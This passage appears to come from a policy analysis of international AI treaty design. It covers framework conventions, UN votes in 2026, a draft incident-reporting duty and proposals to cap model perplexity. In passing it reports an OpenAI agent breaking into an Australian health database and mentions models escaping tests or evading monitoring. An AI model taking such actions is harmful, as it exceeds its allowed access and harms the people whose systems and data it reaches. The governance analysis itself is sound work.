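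| Protocol in force, fast case | Paris Agreement: 11 months | December 2031 |
| Protocol in force, typical case | Median of 13 earlier agreements: about four years | January 2035 |

Even the fast case takes almost five years. The typical gap between a protocol's adoption and its entry into force is about as long as the time since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. An AI protocol adopted that month would be entering into force about now, with rules written before AI agents were in common use.

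A narrow treaty would also take time. The mine ban entered into force 29 months after Canada's invitation. At that pace, an AI treaty would take effect in June 2029. It could take longer if it needed an inspectorate and the participation of the major military powers, since the mine ban had neither.

Governments can also agree to apply a treaty provisionally, before it enters into force. The 1947 trade agreement, GATT, operated this way from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995. Provisional application avoids the wait for ratifications, but it does not help governments that still disagree about the text.

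Standing institutions can respond while treaty talks continue. On 23 September 2026, about two months after the Hugging Face attack, the UN Security Council held a ministerial briefing on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. It was the Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France, which called the meeting, argued that the subject was within the Council's remit because AI makes expertise in cyberattacks and in biological and chemical weapons easier to obtain. The briefing created no new duties for any state.

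The UN already has some of what a framework convention would normally create. In 2025 the General Assembly set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a panel of 40 experts to assess AI's risks and opportunities, according to the United Nations. The panel presents yearly reports to the Dialogue, according to a UN statement reproduced by eTrade for all. By September 2026 it had also published an account of the Hugging Face attack. Governments therefore have a scientific body and a regular meeting without having ratified anything. However, the Dialogue cannot adopt protocols, and no treaty obliges states to give the panel information about their AI companies. A framework convention could add that power and that obligation, which are better reasons for wanting one than a scientific body or a regular meeting.

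### The same argument for nanotechnology

In 2006 the American law professors Abbott, Marchant and Sylvester proposed a framework convention for nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of billionths of a metre. Their paper, *A Framework Convention for Nanotechnology?*, described a dilemma much like the one about AI. Regulating early could block useful products, but waiting could let dangerous ones reach the market. Regulators lacked the data to set exposure limits, and the technology was likely to change a great deal within two decades.

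They wanted rules that governments could revise quickly, with more emphasis at first on sharing information and cooperating with industry. They also wanted governments to act together before national laws diverged, because different rules on genetically modified food had already caused trade disputes. Most importantly, they wanted the institutions in place before an accident, since there would be no time to build them afterwards.

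The proposed convention would have had a scientific committee modelled on the UN's climate panel, national reports, and working groups on subjects such as food and medicine. It would also have supported a common programme for companies to manage the risks of their own products. Governments would have added stricter rules as the evidence improved.

Governments never negotiated such a convention. The OECD developed shared methods for testing nanomaterials, and the European Union changed its existing laws on chemicals and cosmetics to cover them. Abbott and Marchant themselves later wrote in favour of non-binding "soft law" for new technologies. No accident has been large enough to make governments regret not having a treaty.

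Abbott and colleagues also expected governments to take control of the internet's address system. They thought ICANN, the private non-profit that manages it, lacked the legitimacy to make policy. Instead, the American government gave up its remaining oversight in 2016, and ICANN still runs the system. Official institutions may be better than private ones, but a new technology can operate without official ones for longer than their supporters expect.

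Every new technology is uncertain at first, so uncertainty alone cannot show that AI needs a framework convention. A stronger case would rest on how AI differs from nanotechnology. A nanomaterial is a physical product that a national regulator can stop at a factory or a border, and existing chemicals law could be extended to cover it. AI agents can break into a computer in another country within hours, and most countries have no established body of AI law to extend. These differences make international rules more valuable for AI, but they also make speed more important, which counts against waiting for a protocol.

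### One technology, several groups of states

One AI model can help a company write software and help an army analyse drone footage. If states made separate treaties for these uses, the treaties might define the same model differently, and different inspectors might visit the same company. Villalobos and Maas argue that a single framework would make such fragmentation less likely. It could supply common definitions and one body to test models.

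But each issue involves a different group of states. Limits on military AI depend on the states with the strongest armed forces, while rules on the safety of advanced models depend on the few that host leading developers. Sharing AI's benefits requires rich states that will pay and poorer ones that want the help.

Governments' alliances also change with the subject. In October 2026 the United States and Russia both voted against a resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024) had already called the goal of an earlier resolution on such weapons unacceptable. In November 2026 Russia sponsored a UN resolution on civilian AI, and the United States voted against it. If one treaty covered both subjects, Russia might support the civilian provisions and obstruct those on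 weapons.

Chemistry, like AI, is a broad technology, and international law regulates it through separate treaties on chemical weapons, substances that damage the ozone layer, hazardous waste, trade in dangerous pesticides, long-lasting pollutants and mercury. No parent convention covers them all. The treaties on waste, pesticides and long-lasting pollutants have shared a secretariat since the early 2010s and hold their conferences of the parties back to back. Separate AI treaties could share a secretariat and a testing body in the same way.

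That arrangement has gaps, because countries must negotiate from scratch to regulate a chemical that no treaty covers. A framework would be quicker, but only if its members were willing to use it.

The case for a single AI regime is therefore stronger for civilian uses than for AI as a whole. A framework that left out military AI would be somewhat less coherent and would not address some of the most dangerous uses. But it would keep the civilian talks clear of an argument that states have been having in the CCW for twelve years.

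### A few developers and a narrow supply of chips

Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the most capable models. The American company Nvidia designs most of the chips used to train them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. A few governments could therefore control a large share of the world's AI development without waiting for the other 190 or so.

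Villalobos and Maas treat this concentration as a reason to put AI issues in a single treaty regime, but it is at least as good a reason for a small treaty. A climate treaty has to cover emissions from almost every country, whereas a treaty on training advanced models could begin with the governments that control the developers and the chips.

Abbott and colleagues describe three ways to build an international regime in stages. States can start with a framework convention that many join but that requires little, then add stricter requirements. They can start with detailed promises that are not legally binding, then make them binding. Or a few states can make a detailed, binding treaty and admit others later.

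For AI, membership may be the easiest of these to add. If the first members controlled the supply of advanced chips, they could sell the chips only to countries that accepted the treaty's rules. A framework's members have no comparable way to make a reluctant government accept a strict protocol.

There are three main problems with a small deal. First, it needs both the United States and China, so if either refuses there is almost nothing left. (Taiwan is a further complication, because it is not a UN member and China would oppose its joining a treaty as a state. American and Dutch export rules could still reach its chip factories.)

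Second, the concentration may not last. Developers have released capable models that anyone can download, and more efficient training reduces the number of chips a newcomer needs. A treaty with few members might work well for several years and then need many more quickly.

Third, countries with no leading developer can still suffer the harm, as Australia did when an OpenAI agent entered its health database. A good treaty among the main AI powers would protect Australia whether or not it joined, but Australia would have no say in how much risk those powers accepted. UN Secretary-General António Guterres raised a similar objection in July 2026, saying that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies" (Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026).

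The objection about fairness is serious, but a small treaty could still reduce the danger. Limits on training the most capable models could probably start with a few countries. Rules on how people use those models need far more countries, because users are everywhere.

### An illusion of regulation

Villalobos and Maas warn that a vague convention could crowd out better solutions and create the illusion that the world has regulated AI. States might ratify the parent convention, take credit for it and then refuse every protocol. Ministers could answer demands for action by pointing to the treaty, and their diplomats could spend years attending its meetings.

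The Council of Europe's AI convention is not in force and does not limit the most powerful models, though readers might assume otherwise because many reports call it the first binding AI treaty.

Villalobos and Maas nevertheless suggest that a vague agreement may be better than none, because it would create bodies that could slowly fill the gaps, such as a conference of the parties or a network of national contact points. This argument is fair if the alternative is no agreement, but weaker if the convention takes up the time and goodwill that a narrow treaty needed.

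There is little sign so far that vague agreements have made governments complacent about AI. Only five delegations mentioned AI in the General Assembly's annual debate four years ago. In September 2026, two years after the Council of Europe's convention opened for signature, AI came up in 128 of 194 statements. This is weak evidence, because speeches don't commit governments to anything and the Hugging Face attack had just been in the news. A global convention that included every major power would also reassure governments much more than one European treaty with a single ratification.

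The risk probably depends on what the parent convention requires before any protocol exists. If states must at least report serious incidents, outsiders can see whether governments are doing anything, but if the convention only requires "appropriate measures", a government can claim success from the start.

### Can a framework bridge the political divisions?

Framework conventions have brought hostile governments into one treaty. Villalobos and Maas cite the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which states on both sides of the Cold War joined. They think an AI convention could do the same by combining general duties to reduce the risks of advanced AI with broad commitments to share its benefits. Each side would get something it wanted, and protocols would settle the details.

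In 2024 they also described what might happen without such a convention. The United States and its allies might make a treaty on the safety of AI models, with duties mild enough to protect their lead. Developing countries that felt excluded might then form a second regime, led by China, with strong duties to share benefits and strict measures against risk.

Only part of this has happened. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to create the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia among the founders. Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026) describes the agreement as a treaty. President Xi Jinping presented the organisation as a response to the Global South, much as Villalobos and Maas had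 predicted.

The organisation is much less strict than the regime they had in mind. Its stated aims are that AI should be beneficial, safe and fair, and Xinhua mentions no limits on developers. It is also not clearly a rival to the UN, since Guterres attended the signing and called it a "natural development" of a plan that Xi had proposed in 2023. The UN's own Global Dialogue opened the same month, so governments that want a worldwide discussion now have at least two places to hold it.

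The United States has not created a competing treaty on model safety, and it has objected to the UN's AI bodies. In February 2026 the US representative called the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations. In September the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Bloomberg reported that in November President Trump told foreign leaders the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation".

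Kratsios's warning is a particular problem for a framework convention, which is designed to turn dialogue into rules. Reluctant governments usually join one because the first step requires little of them. If a government already expects the second step and does not want it, vague wording in the parent convention will not reassure it.

The American government is more willing to deal with China directly. The Center on International Cooperation describes governments working on AI at three levels in September: a narrow US–China deal on AI incidents, the UN's processes, and coalitions of like-minded states. A deal on incidents is far less than a limit on training. But it shows that two rivals can discuss a specific danger while disagreeing about global governance, which supports narrow agreements more than a broad framework.

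Other governments want binding rules. In September Finland and Norway led a declaration calling for binding oversight of frontier AI, and Singapore suggested a UN framework convention. Some Western governments thus wanted binding oversight, the United States rejected it, and many developing countries were more concerned with access to AI and a voice in decisions about it. These differences, rather than a choice between an American treaty and a Chinese one, were the main division in 2026.

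### What the November vote was about

The UN General Assembly's votes on AI have become more divided since 2024.

| Date | Text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | American-led resolution on safe and trustworthy AI | Adopted without a vote |
| July 2024 | Chinese-led resolution on helping countries build AI capacity | Adopted without a vote |
| August 2025 | Creation of the scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Adopted without a vote |
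| February 2026 | Approval of the panel's 40 members | 117 to 2 |
| November 2026 | Russian-led draft on the UN's role in civilian AI, in committee | 79 to 57 |

AP (2026) reported the February figure and identified the United States as one of the two opponents. The November vote was about something narrower than global AI governance, so it does not show that support for global governance collapsed.

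The Russian draft would affirm the UN's role as a place to discuss non-military uses of AI in development, and it supports the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. Парламентская газета's *В ООН одобрили российский проект резолюции по управлению ИИ* (2026), an article in the Russian parliament's newspaper, adds that the 13-paragraph text calls for respect for human rights throughout an AI system's life. The draft does not propose a treaty or set rules for AI companies, and General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding. The draft must still go to the full Assembly in December.

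Reports differ on the number of abstentions and the date of the vote, but neither difference changes the outcome. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) cites the UN for its count of 47 abstentions and dates the vote to 25 November. Russian reports give 42 abstentions, and Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) appeared while it was still 24 November in New York.

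Brazil, China, Egypt and India were among those in favour. Many objections were about procedure. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said the draft tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before governments had discussed the substance. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. The United States objected that the text favoured particular technologies and approaches.

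Only two states voted against the scientific panel in February, so at least 55 of the 57 states that voted against the Russian draft had not voted against the panel. Norway voted against the draft although it had just helped lead the call for binding oversight of frontier AI. A government could therefore reject the draft and still want international AI rules. Some states may also have been unwilling to support any text sponsored by Russia, whose co-sponsors were Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea.

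Recorded votes are common at the UN, so the loss of consensus is not unique to AI. In 2025 the Assembly's disarmament committee held recorded votes on 49 of its 63 texts, according to the United Nations. The committee that handled the AI draft voted on 12 of the 13 texts it approved at that meeting. But few texts met as much opposition as the AI draft. The same committee's text on international trade, for example, had only three opponents.

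The vote doesn't show a united bloc behind China or Russia either. At least 50 of the 79 states that voted in favour were not founders of the Shanghai organisation. Mexico supported the draft but asked governments to respect the existing mandates of the panel and the Dialogue. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to participate meaningfully in the second Dialogue, due in New York in 2027.

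Zambia's complaint points to a bargain that a framework could offer. Poorer countries want money, technology and a real say in decisions, while Finland, Norway and others want binding oversight of advanced models. Russia's deputy UN ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, told Sputnik that Western resistance was especially evident on technology sharing and development assistance. His account is partisan, but if it is even partly right, such a bargain would require more help than Western governments have been willing to offer.

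A framework might therefore bridge the division between developing countries and Western governments that want rules. It would not bring in the United States while the American government opposes global governance of AI. Other states could adopt a convention anyway and hope that a later American government joins. Members of the biodiversity convention have waited since 1993 for the United States to join. A similar wait would be a bigger problem for AI, because many of the companies that the protocols would need to cover are American.

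## Can an AI convention combine a wide scope with narrow, specific obligations?

Villalobos and Maas recommend a hybrid convention that would cover most AI issues, set detailed rules where states already agree, and leave the rest to protocols. This gives governments an alternative to vague AI duties for almost every state or strict ones for a few.

| Element | What they propose | Weakness it addresses |
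|---|---|---|
| Wide scope | One treaty for banned uses, scientific assessment, safety standards, shared benefits, joint research, emergencies and compliance | Fragmented rules |
| Specific duties | Detailed rules on points of agreement, such as bans on some dangerous systems | Vague duties |
| Early verification | A body that can check compliance at once, or a basic system that the COP can develop | Checks that wait for a protocol |
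| Listed protocols | Subjects that states must negotiate, perhaps by set dates | Protocols that take decades |
| Economic incentives | Access to markets or AI benefits for states that comply | Weak reasons to join and comply |

The wide scope is the easiest part to draft, because a general duty to cooperate on research or emergencies commits a government to very little. The other four parts depend on assumptions about how governments behave, and existing treaties provide some evidence on each.

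### Do states agree on rules, or only on phrases?

Villalobos and Maas find common ground among states in two General Assembly resolutions from 2024, which supported AI that respects human rights, benefits all of humanity and is "safe, secure and trustworthy". But a government could call a model trustworthy after an outside audit, the company's own tests, or no tests at all. The resolutions passed without a vote partly because they did not settle such questions. Even non-binding language can now divide governments. In November 2026, 57 of them voted against the Russian draft on civilian AI.

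Villalobos and Maas also see growing support for banning some types or uses of AI. They cite the EU's AI Act, a paper on American and Chinese views of extreme risks, and a 2017 open letter about autonomous weapons. Only the AI Act is a law. It mostly bans particular uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and does not ban advanced systems as such.

One of their suggested red lines, a possible ban on highly advanced AI that can plan over long periods, is already outdated. Companies now sell agents that plan and carry out long tasks, so a ban written in those words in 2024 might now cover ordinary office software.

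Agreement on narrower subjects looks more promising. In September 2026 Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state in Singapore, said countries could find common ground on testing models, adding safeguards, reporting incidents and keeping communication channels open. He said the point "is not to make every country regulate AI in the same ..." (Lee, 2026, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*). Tan wanted countries to agree on when a model's capabilities should trigger extra safeguards, but he did not suggest a threshold.

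Some governments have gone further on incident reporting and passed laws. The EU requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A 2025 California law gives developers 15 days to report, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The laws differ on deadlines and definitions, but both require developers to report serious incidents, and negotiators could put that basic rule in a treaty.

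Specific rules also take longer to write. Jasper Finke, an expert who helped shape the Council of Europe's AI convention, said its negotiators settled for abstract principles because they were short of time, according to dig.watch. A hybrid convention with one or two specific duties is therefore more realistic than one with a dozen.

### Checking compliance from the start

A treaty can provide for inspections from its first day only if somebody is ready to carry them out. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty could rely on an existing inspectorate. AI has no such inspectorate, although several governments have AI safety institutes.

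Villalobos and Maas propose a fallback in which the convention creates a basic system and the conference of the parties develops it without a protocol. The Biological Weapons Convention shows that parties may not comply with measures developed this way. In 1986, its parties agreed to exchange yearly reports on their laboratories and disease outbreaks, but the treaty text did not require them to. For most of the following decades, fewer than half of the parties submitted reports.

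An AI convention could avoid this with a clause requiring every party to report in the form the COP decides. The COP could then add questions each year, and a party that ignored them would be in breach. Inspections would be harder to add this way, because a government that had agreed to answer questions would probably insist on a new treaty before letting foreign inspectors into its data centres.

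### Can a duty to negotiate produce a result?

A duty to negotiate an AI protocol would make it unlawful for a government to refuse to talk, but it could not force the government to accept a text. The Permanent Court of International Justice advised in 1931 that an obligation to negotiate does not imply an obligation to reach an agreement. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has required its nuclear powers since 1970 to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. The International Court of Justice said in 1996 that they must also bring those talks to a conclusion, but they still have their weapons.

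A deadline may still help. The World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of WHO's member states, adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, according to WHO, but left an annex for later. Under the annex, countries would quickly share dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences, and in return get a fair share of the vaccines, tests and medicines companies develop from them.

WHO reported that a working group was to submit the annex to the Assembly in 2026. On 1 May that year, its members agreed they needed more time, according to WHO (2026), and on 22 May the Assembly gave them another year. Their September meeting ended without consensus. In *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, written for the advocacy group Third World Network, Ramakrishnan (2026) writes that they were still discussing what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential". The same month, Health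 Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026) reported the concerns of one of the agreement's architects. In November, the member states reaffirmed their aim of finishing by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

The hardest questions concern contracts with users of the system, such as vaccine manufacturers. The agreement already provides that participating manufacturers should offer WHO 20% of their output in a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation. But states disagree about when those duties should start and how detailed the contracts should be. Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, reports that more than 80 states proposed standard contracts that would attach enforceable duties to access from the outset. The EU and other industrialised countries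 replied that rigid terms could slow research and burden small companies.

The deadline did produce some progress. In July the African states and the EU each presented a full model of the system. Both included legally binding contracts and a laboratory network coordinated by WHO, but the African one gave countries more control over their samples and data. Deadlines can therefore push governments to make detailed proposals, even if they then miss the date.

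States cannot sign the Pandemic Agreement until the Assembly adopts the annex, so the whole treaty is delayed. A year and a half after the agreement was adopted, it binds no one, even on subjects that the negotiators settled in 2025. By contrast, the Basel Convention's rules on shipping waste took effect although its liability protocol never did.

The link addressed developing countries' reasonable fear that they would have to hand over pathogens while the promise of vaccines stayed vague, and the agreement requires the two kinds of sharing to proceed "on an equal footing". An AI convention could face the same problem. If it contained precise safety duties but left help with computing power and skills to a later protocol, poorer states might see it as a bad bargain. Negotiators could include one specific benefit from the start, such as a fund of a stated size, without delaying the treaty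 until every detail was settled.

### Negotiating the protocols at the same time

The UN's planned convention on international tax cooperation takes another approach, with governments negotiating it alongside its first two protocols. One protocol covers taxing cross-border services in a digital economy, and the other covers tax disputes. The General Assembly approved the terms for the talks in December 2024, by 119 votes to 9 with 43 abstentions, and asked for all three texts in late 2027. A state will be able to join the convention without joining either protocol.

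Negotiating a convention and its first protocol together lets governments see what the general duties will lead to before they accept them. It also avoids a gap between adopting the convention and starting on the protocol. But delegates must do more at once, and a dispute over the protocol can take up time that the convention needs.

The United States left the UN tax talks in February 2025, during a session on procedure, before delegates had drafted any of the texts. It objected to the aims of the process, so neither vague nor specific wording would have answered its objection. The American position on UN governance of AI is similar.

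### How good is the evidence for incentives?

Villalobos and Maas write that research has "empirically demonstrated" that treaties work better when they link legal duties to economic incentives. The 2022 review they cite, by Hoffman and colleagues, found only an association between enforcement mechanisms and better results. This does not demonstrate that enforcement improves results, because governments may accept sanctions mainly in treaties they already expect to keep. In addition, the mechanisms it linked to better results punished members for breaches, which is different from rewarding states for joining.

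The ozone treaty's limits on trade with non-members are a closer precedent, but its members accounted for most of the market. If the United States stayed out of an AI convention, the members would have to threaten to shut out models that their own companies use every day. The EU could make that threat more credibly than a small country. World trade rules would also complicate the threat, since they generally forbid countries to discriminate between their trading partners' goods, though exceptions for safety and security might apply.

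Conditional benefits have a precedent in the nuclear field, where states that renounced nuclear weapons were promised help with civilian nuclear power. But an AI convention can offer only what its members have, and without the United States or China it would have few advanced chips or leading models to share.

Villalobos and Maas add that companies in countries outside a treaty may follow its rules anyway so they can sell to its members. That would make AI safer, but it would also weaken the incentive to join, because a government could let its companies comply without accepting any obligations itself.

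### A worked example: reporting AI incidents

Incident reporting is a good candidate for a specific duty that applies from the first day. It doesn't stop anyone from building a model, and countries with leading developers would benefit from learning about one another's failures. The table uses illustrative figures to show how drafters might divide the subject between the convention and an annex.

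| Part | Draft in plain words | How states can change it |
|---|---|---|
| General duty | Each party takes appropriate measures to prevent serious harm from AI and helps the others learn from failures. | Amendment, with ratification |
| First-day duty | Each party requires developers to report a serious incident involving a frontier model to a national authority within 72 hours of discovering it. The authority tells the secretariat and any affected state within another 24 hours. | Amendment, with ratification |
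| Annex | A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, or one that scores above a set level in agreed tests. A serious incident is a death, a break-in to an outside computer system, the theft of a model, or damage above $10 million. | Vote of the COP |
| Updating rule | The COP reviews the annex every year with scientific advice. If it cannot reach consensus, two thirds of the parties can change the annex, including a majority of those that host frontier developers and a majority of the others. Changes bind every party after 90 days. | Amendment, with ratification |

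Suppose this treaty had been in force in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent gained access to an Australian government site for health statistics. OpenAI would have had 72 hours from discovering the break-in to tell the American authority, and Australia would have known within 96 hours of the discovery. Nobody would have needed to estimate the damage first, because the annex requires reports of any break-in to an outside system. The reporting duty would have to cover models still in testing, which the Council of Europe's convention mostly leaves out.

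All this assumes that the United States had joined. Otherwise, the first-day duty would not have reached OpenAI through the American government. To cover that case, drafters could also require each party to demand reports from any developer that offers models in its territory, wherever the incident happened. Australia could then have made reporting a condition of selling to Australian customers. This would be a modest use of market access, and much easier to defend than a general ban on products from countries outside the treaty. But it would not cover developers that don't offer their models to others.

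Companies might also fail to notice an incident, or hide it. As a basic check, the secretariat could publish the number of reports from each party every year. If a country with several frontier developers reported none, other governments would have grounds to ask why. The convention could also require developers to keep records of what their agents did and protect employees who report a cover-up. Because a full report might help attackers, only the affected states should receive it at first, while the others get a summary.

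The double majority in the updating rule follows the voting rule for adjustments under the Montreal Protocol. If only the United States and China host developers, a majority of host countries would require both, so either could block any change. That would make it easier for them to join, but the threshold might stay the same for years.

Governments do not need a framework convention to agree on reporting. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986, they agreed a single-issue treaty on early notification of nuclear accidents by September, and it entered into force in October. Both the Soviet Union and the United States signed it. The treaty requires reports to the International Atomic Energy Agency and to states that may be affected, but reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary. A framework would mainly add a conference of the parties (COP) that can update the definitions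 and build on what the reports reveal.

### Why the threshold belongs in an annex

AI companies disagree about how to measure the capabilities they might need to limit. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing between 10 equally likely options. A better model might have a perplexity of 8. Researchers often use the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which in this example would fall from 2.30 to 2.08.

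Eight days later, in *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman backed perplexity as the measure. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

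Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. One is that developers measure loss after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The measurement therefore misses what the model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards it for solving problems. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives the figures Kaplan used for four OpenAI models. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss.

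| Model | Pretraining loss | Overall capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |

So a limit on loss could have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, which was more capable. Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could, with very little effort, change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. The third is that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of unintended behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

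Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) had raised similar problems in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, noting that Pachocki had already acknowledged that gains also come from outside pretraining and that companies' figures are difficult to compare. They think a perplexity limit would be useful, but less so than other ways to slow development. They also suggest that a developer could easily game the limit with a model that never used the letter "Z", which would predict ordinary text worse but could still be extremely capable.

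Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much a cap could slow progress. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, capability scores at a fixed perplexity rose about 52% as fast as the scores of the best such models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same were true of the leading companies' private models, a cap could at most roughly halve the pace of progress. Ivanov is unsure that the result would hold for those models, especially if a cap pushed companies to work harder on everything it didn't cover.

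The alternatives also have problems. Kaplan would also track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. But *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Westover and Sheffield would restrict the compute that companies spend on making models more capable (*How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, 2026). Someone would have to decide which work counts, and companies would have a reason to relabel theirs.

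If treaty drafters had put a perplexity limit in the main text of a convention on 30 November, they would have had reason to reconsider it by 4 December. Changing it would have required an amendment and years of ratifications. If the limit were in an annex, the COP could quickly change the number or replace the measure itself. It might need to replace the measure because training methods change. In January 2025, Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that governments were basing their laws on the scale of pretraining just as companies were turning to other ways of improving their models.

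However, while an annex makes a wrong threshold easier to correct, it doesn't help governments find the right one. The choice of measure is also political, since a limit on training compute and a limit on test scores could affect different companies. Governments may be reluctant to let a majority make that choice for them. The draft on incident reporting reduces the problem by using two measures, either of which is enough to trigger the obligation, and by keeping the consequences modest, so that if the threshold is too low, some companies will write unnecessary reports. By contrast, a capability limit that is too low will stop useful models, and one that is too high may let through a dangerous model.

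### Will specific duties drive states away?

A wide scope should attract many states, but each specific obligation gives some of them a reason not to join. If enough states stay out, a convention that combines the two will have as few members as a narrow treaty, while still following the slow procedures of a framework convention.

In the earlier ten-year calculation, which used invented figures, the pure framework covered 90% of the harmful activity at a depth of 0.1, so it was worth 0.09 a year. If a first-day duty doubled the depth to 0.2, the convention would be worth more than the pure framework as long as it still covered over 45% of the activity. It could therefore still be worth more after losing many small states, but perhaps not after losing the United States, which may host more than half of frontier model development.

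An AI convention could put the specific duties in optional protocols that open for signature on the same day as the convention, much as the tax negotiators plan to do. Reluctant states could then join the convention alone. But the countries with the leading developers might do that too, and a reporting duty would then bind only countries with nothing to report. Requiring states to join a minimum number of protocols, as the CCW does, would only partly solve this problem.

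Drafters could instead give states different duties. A country with no frontier developers might only have to appoint a contact point and pass on what it learned, while a country with them would have to enforce the full reporting rule. This should keep most poorer states in the treaty, but it would do less to keep the countries that matter most, because they would carry nearly all the burden. Money helped bring developing countries into the Montreal Protocol, but it is unlikely to persuade the United States or China.

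Reciprocity might lead the United States and China to exchange reports of AI incidents, since each government would like to know when one of the other country's models breaks out of a test. The two governments were already discussing AI incidents in September 2026. The convention could therefore include a clause that lets members accept reports made under a separate agreement with comparable standards. The Basel Convention has a similar clause for trade in waste with non-parties. Members could then receive information from an agreement between the United States and China without either country joining the convention, provided both consented to share it.

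The American case also weakens the objection, because the United States has already rejected much vaguer proposals at the UN. Leaving out the reporting duty would probably not persuade it to join. The states the duty might deter are those that would have joined a vague convention and have developers, or hope to have them soon. Drafters could give these states a year or two before the duty applies.

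These replies work much less well for a limit on capabilities. A country that reports an incident loses some secrecy, but one that stops a training run while its rivals continue may lose its lead. Neither a delay nor a separate protocol would solve this problem if any major developer's government could refuse the protocol. The main AI powers would probably have to agree on such a limit among themselves first.
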